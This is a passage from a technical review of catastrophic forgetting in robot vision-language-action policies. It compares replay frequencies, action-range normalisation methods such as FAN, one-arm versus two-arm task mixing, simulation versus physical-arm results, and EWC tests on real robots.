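Storing a single demonstration per task cut the loss from 81 points to 9. That demonstration was only 0.2% of the task's 500, but it covered every phase of the movement. In the LIBERO experiments, Pi0 forgot most of what it had learned with the same percentage of data stored, which amounted to ten scattered time steps per task. Buffer ratios are therefore a poor basis for comparing studies whose datasets differ in size.

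Replaying old episodes infrequently caused more forgetting than storing only a few of them. At a replay frequency of 0.05, the policy forgot more with 25 stored episodes per task than at the normal frequency with one per task.

The smaller differences in the table mean little. *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory that reuses some of these results, reports that each score averages ten attempts. If a policy completes each task in 90% of attempts and otherwise scores nothing, chance gives BWT over four tasks a standard deviation of nearly 7 points. Partial credit reduces this noise, but BWT values of +0.25 and +1.50 are still indistinguishable.

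The highest BWT, +8.68 at a replay frequency of 0.5, came with worse learning of new tasks. Since no final score can exceed 100, the first four tasks must have averaged at most 91.3 just after learning, compared with 96.3 at a frequency of 0.2. The policy still had 4,000 steps on each new task, but it spent another 4,000 on the old ones. As with Pi0 on LIBERO-Long, part of the positive BWT probably comes from late learning of the earlier tasks.

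### When the same output means a different motion

Replay worked this well only with a suitable choice of *action normalisation*. A policy like Pi0.5 doesn't output movements in degrees. Before training, a program rescales each component of the action $a$ so that nearly all values lie between −1 and 1:

$$\tilde a=2\,\frac{a-q_{0.01}}{q_{0.99}-q_{0.01}}-1,$$

where $q_{0.01}$ and $q_{0.99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that component in some reference dataset. The policy learns to predict $\tilde a$, and the program reverses the formula to move the robot.

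Suppose a joint turns by between −4° and 4° per step when the robot stacks bowls, and by between −1° and 1° when it presses a button. If each task's outputs are scaled to its own range, an output of 0.5 turns the joint by 2° in the bowl task and by 0.5° in the button task, so the policy has to learn different outputs for the same movement. If the program decodes a bowl policy's outputs with the button's range, the joint turns only a quarter as far as it should.

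Zhu and colleagues compared three methods of choosing the range: using each task's own range, using the first task's range throughout, and training with each task's own range but testing with the first task's. Hong and colleagues added two more methods and repeated the comparison with the tasks in a different order. All the policies used replay. The table gives final average scores, with backward transfer (BWT) averaged over the four sequences.

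| Range | One arm, original order | One arm, new order | Two arms, original order | Two arms, new order | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own | 74.2 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 42.3 | −6.3 |
| First task's throughout | 97.2 | 45.7 | 97.2 | 68.0 | 0.4 |
| Own in training, first task's in testing | 51.3 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 13.0 | −1.4 |
| Recomputed at every stage | 73.7 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 32.5 | −22.7 |
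| FAN | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 0.1 |

The original study averaged 97.2 using the first task's range, but that result depended on bowl stacking coming first. When the sequence began with the button task, the average fell to 45.7. BWT on that sequence was still 0.1, because the policy had failed to learn the later tasks properly rather than forgotten them. In the example above, the button's range turns a 4° bowl movement into a training target of 4, far outside the usual limits. In the real data, narrow first-task ranges magnified some movements 12-fold with one arm and 35-fold with two, compared with FAN's range.

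Recomputing the range at every stage caused the most measured forgetting. Each update changes the motion that a given output produces, so a policy would move the robot differently even if its weights stayed the same. Replay has to correct for that change as well as for the effects of learning a new task.

Foresight action normalization (FAN) fixes the range before the first task. Operators record eight trajectories that cover the movements they expect the robot to need, such as reaching, pushing and rotating, without using any objects from the tasks. The percentiles of these trajectories set the range for all the tasks. The operators have to anticipate the movements fairly well, because a range 2.5 times as wide lowered the average score by about 24 points on each reordered sequence. With a wider range, a small error in the output becomes a larger error in the motion. Hong and colleagues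 used no task data to fix the range, but their laboratory had already run the same ten tasks on the same arms. That experience may have helped them choose the calibration movements, so a new robot with unfamiliar tasks would be a harder test.

### Mixing one-arm and two-arm tasks

Zhu and colleagues also trained one policy on all ten tasks, alternating between single-arm and two-arm tasks. With a replay frequency of 0.2, learning a single-arm task badly damaged the two-arm skills.

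The policy always outputs 14 numbers, seven for each arm. In a single-arm demonstration, the seven for the idle arm are all zero, so every new example trains the policy to keep that arm still, even though two-arm tasks need it to move. The researchers also argue that coordinating two arms is more complex and therefore easier to disrupt. The buffer rule may have added to the forgetting. Because the two-arm tasks had fewer demonstrations, the buffer held six episodes of each by the tenth task, compared with 11 of each single-arm task.

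To fix this, the researchers raised the replay frequency to 0.3 and drew two-arm episodes twice as often as single-arm ones. Two-arm replay then makes up 20% of all batches and single-arm replay 10%. An even split at the old frequency would have given each 10%, so the new schedule doubles two-arm replay without reducing single-arm replay. It also raises the training per task from 5,000 steps to about 5,700. Backward transfer over the ten tasks was −2.7, and forward transfer averaged +8.7. The researchers changed the frequency and the balance together, so either change alone might have been enough.

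### Do simulated experiments underestimate forgetting?

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons to distrust simulation studies of VLAs: the tasks are too similar, pretraining data may overlap with the benchmarks, and some studies compute action ranges from tasks the robot has not yet encountered. They conclude that VLAs forget more on real data than simulations suggested.

The simulated and physical results agree better than that conclusion implies. The policies that forgot little in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* used replay. Without it, Pi0 lost about three quarters of its success on old LIBERO-Object tasks. On physical arms, Pi0.5 lost about four fifths of its score on the single-arm tasks and three quarters on the two-arm ones. With a buffer ratio of 0.2, forgetting was close to zero in both settings. The objection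 about similar tasks applies more strongly to *Simple Recipe Works*, whose policies kept their skills without replay while practising closely related tasks. The physical experiments trained policies on demonstrations rather than through practice, so they don't test that result.

Similar tasks can also interfere with each other the most. In *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) taught a physical arm to open three jars of identical shape with different labels and lid textures. One lid turned counterclockwise, one turned clockwise and one lifted straight off. With sequential fine-tuning, the arm handled every jar the way it had learned to handle the latest one. Uniform replay reduced the forgetting, but a buffer large enough to preserve the first skill made the second hard to learn. In simulation, the researchers examined 80 pairings of LIBERO-Goal tasks.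 Five lowered success on the old task by an average of 20 percentage points, while the other 75 caused no loss on average.

Their remedy is to store more data from the moments of conflict. The program finds situations in the new task that the policy represents like old ones but where it would choose the wrong action, then adds the most similar old data to the buffer. With the jars, these moments came around contact with the lid, where the old skill required moving right and the new one required moving left. This raised overall success to 1.7 times that of uniform replay, both with the jars and in a sweater-folding experiment.

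Policies can also follow the wrong instruction when scenes look alike. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA in simulation to put a bowl on a stove and then on a cabinet, with 100 stored frames of the stove task for replay. When they then told the robot to put the bowl on the stove, it put it on the cabinet in 47 of 50 attempts with one random seed and 49 of 50 with another. Doubling the replayed examples in each update did not eliminate the problem. The ten tasks of Zhu and colleagues use different objects, so a policy can usually identify the task from the camera images. Their benchmark may be easier than LIBERO-Goal in this respect.

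To keep old instructions tied to old goals, Chen and colleagues pair images from the new task with an old instruction and train the new policy to respond as the previous policy does. *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea but favours images that contain the objects the instruction mentions. An older method, learning without forgetting, pairs the new images with the new instruction, so the demonstrated action and the old policy's action become conflicting targets for the same input. Both teams report that their methods also helped on physical robots.

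Overlap with pretraining data can't explain all of the retention in simulation, because the version of Pi0 with no pretraining also forgot little when the buffer was large. Overlap could matter more with small buffers. It could also affect physical experiments, because Pi0.5's pretraining data may include other robots performing similar household tasks.

The objection about future tasks is sound, and the normalisation experiments show how much the choice of action range can matter. But good retention doesn't require knowing the later tasks, since FAN had almost no forgetting without using their data. A range that covers later tasks would mainly make those tasks easier to learn, so a simulated study that uses such a range may overstate final success more than it understates forgetting.

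### Reinforcement learning on real arms

*Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences* (Xie and Finn, 2021) was a forerunner of demonstration replay. A physical arm learned ten tasks by trial and error, including capping a bottle and inserting a block, and the system stored all data from earlier practice. When a new task began, the system recalculated the rewards in the stored data as if the robot had been attempting the new task, then trained a new policy on that data before the arm moved.

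During practice, a classifier learned to distinguish old records from new ones, and the program kept only the old records that could plausibly have come from the new task. After 10,000 steps, or about 33 minutes of movement, the arm finished an average of 0.75 cm from its goal, compared with 1.83 cm for policies that learned from scratch. In simulation, mixing in all the old records gave worse policies than filtering them, which is consistent with the failure of unfiltered replay in Continual World.

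Xie and Finn aimed to speed up learning and explicitly did not address forgetting. Each task had its own policy, so later training couldn't damage earlier skills. Their experiment supports keeping old data, but it doesn't test whether replay can preserve many skills in one network.

Liu and colleagues also tested LifeLong-RFT, which doesn't require the arm to practise, on a physical robot. The policy learned from 20 demonstrations to pull open a drawer and succeeded every time, but it hung a Chinese knot, a soft cord ornament, in only 60% of attempts.

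### EWC and PackNet on real arms

Zhu and colleagues did not test EWC or PackNet, so their results don't show how the three families rank. The closest tests of EWC on physical robots involve one task under changing conditions.

In *Continual Domain Randomization*, Josifovski, Auddy and colleagues (2024) trained small policies in a simulator, adding delays, variations in joint behaviour and sensor noise one at a time. They used EWC to try to preserve what the policy had learned from each. They then ran the finished policies on a physical arm without further training. On a reaching task, policies trained with online EWC stayed at least six times closer to the target than fine-tuned ones.

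EWC did not consistently improve grasping. Online EWC succeeded in 60% or 20% of attempts, depending on the order of training, compared with 40% for fine-tuning in either order. Ordinary EWC succeeded in 20%. The researchers also tested ten penalty strengths between 1 and 50,000 on the reaching task. Weak penalties gave results similar to fine-tuning, strong ones prevented adaptation, and intermediate ones worked best on the real arm. The LIBERO studies that reported poor results for EWC do not describe a similar search.

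In a later experiment, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) continued training a policy on the physical arm (*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). The policy had already learned to reach four targets in simulation, and the arm then practised each target in turn for 100 attempts. Without EWC, the policy became too specialised in the current target and did worse on the others. With EWC, it adapted more slowly but did almost equally well on all four, and it improved on the starting policy overall. These results are averages over five random seeds.

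This is evidence that EWC can protect a skill during physical practice. But reaching four targets is far simpler than learning ten different tasks, and the network had only two hidden layers of 64 units. The penalty also stayed anchored to the original policy from simulation, so the experiment did not test whether EWC can protect each new skill as more are learned.

PackNet appears to have had no comparable test on a physical robot. The physical test of CLARE's adapters involved switching between two tasks, which is a different problem from fitting a long sequence of tasks into one pruned network.
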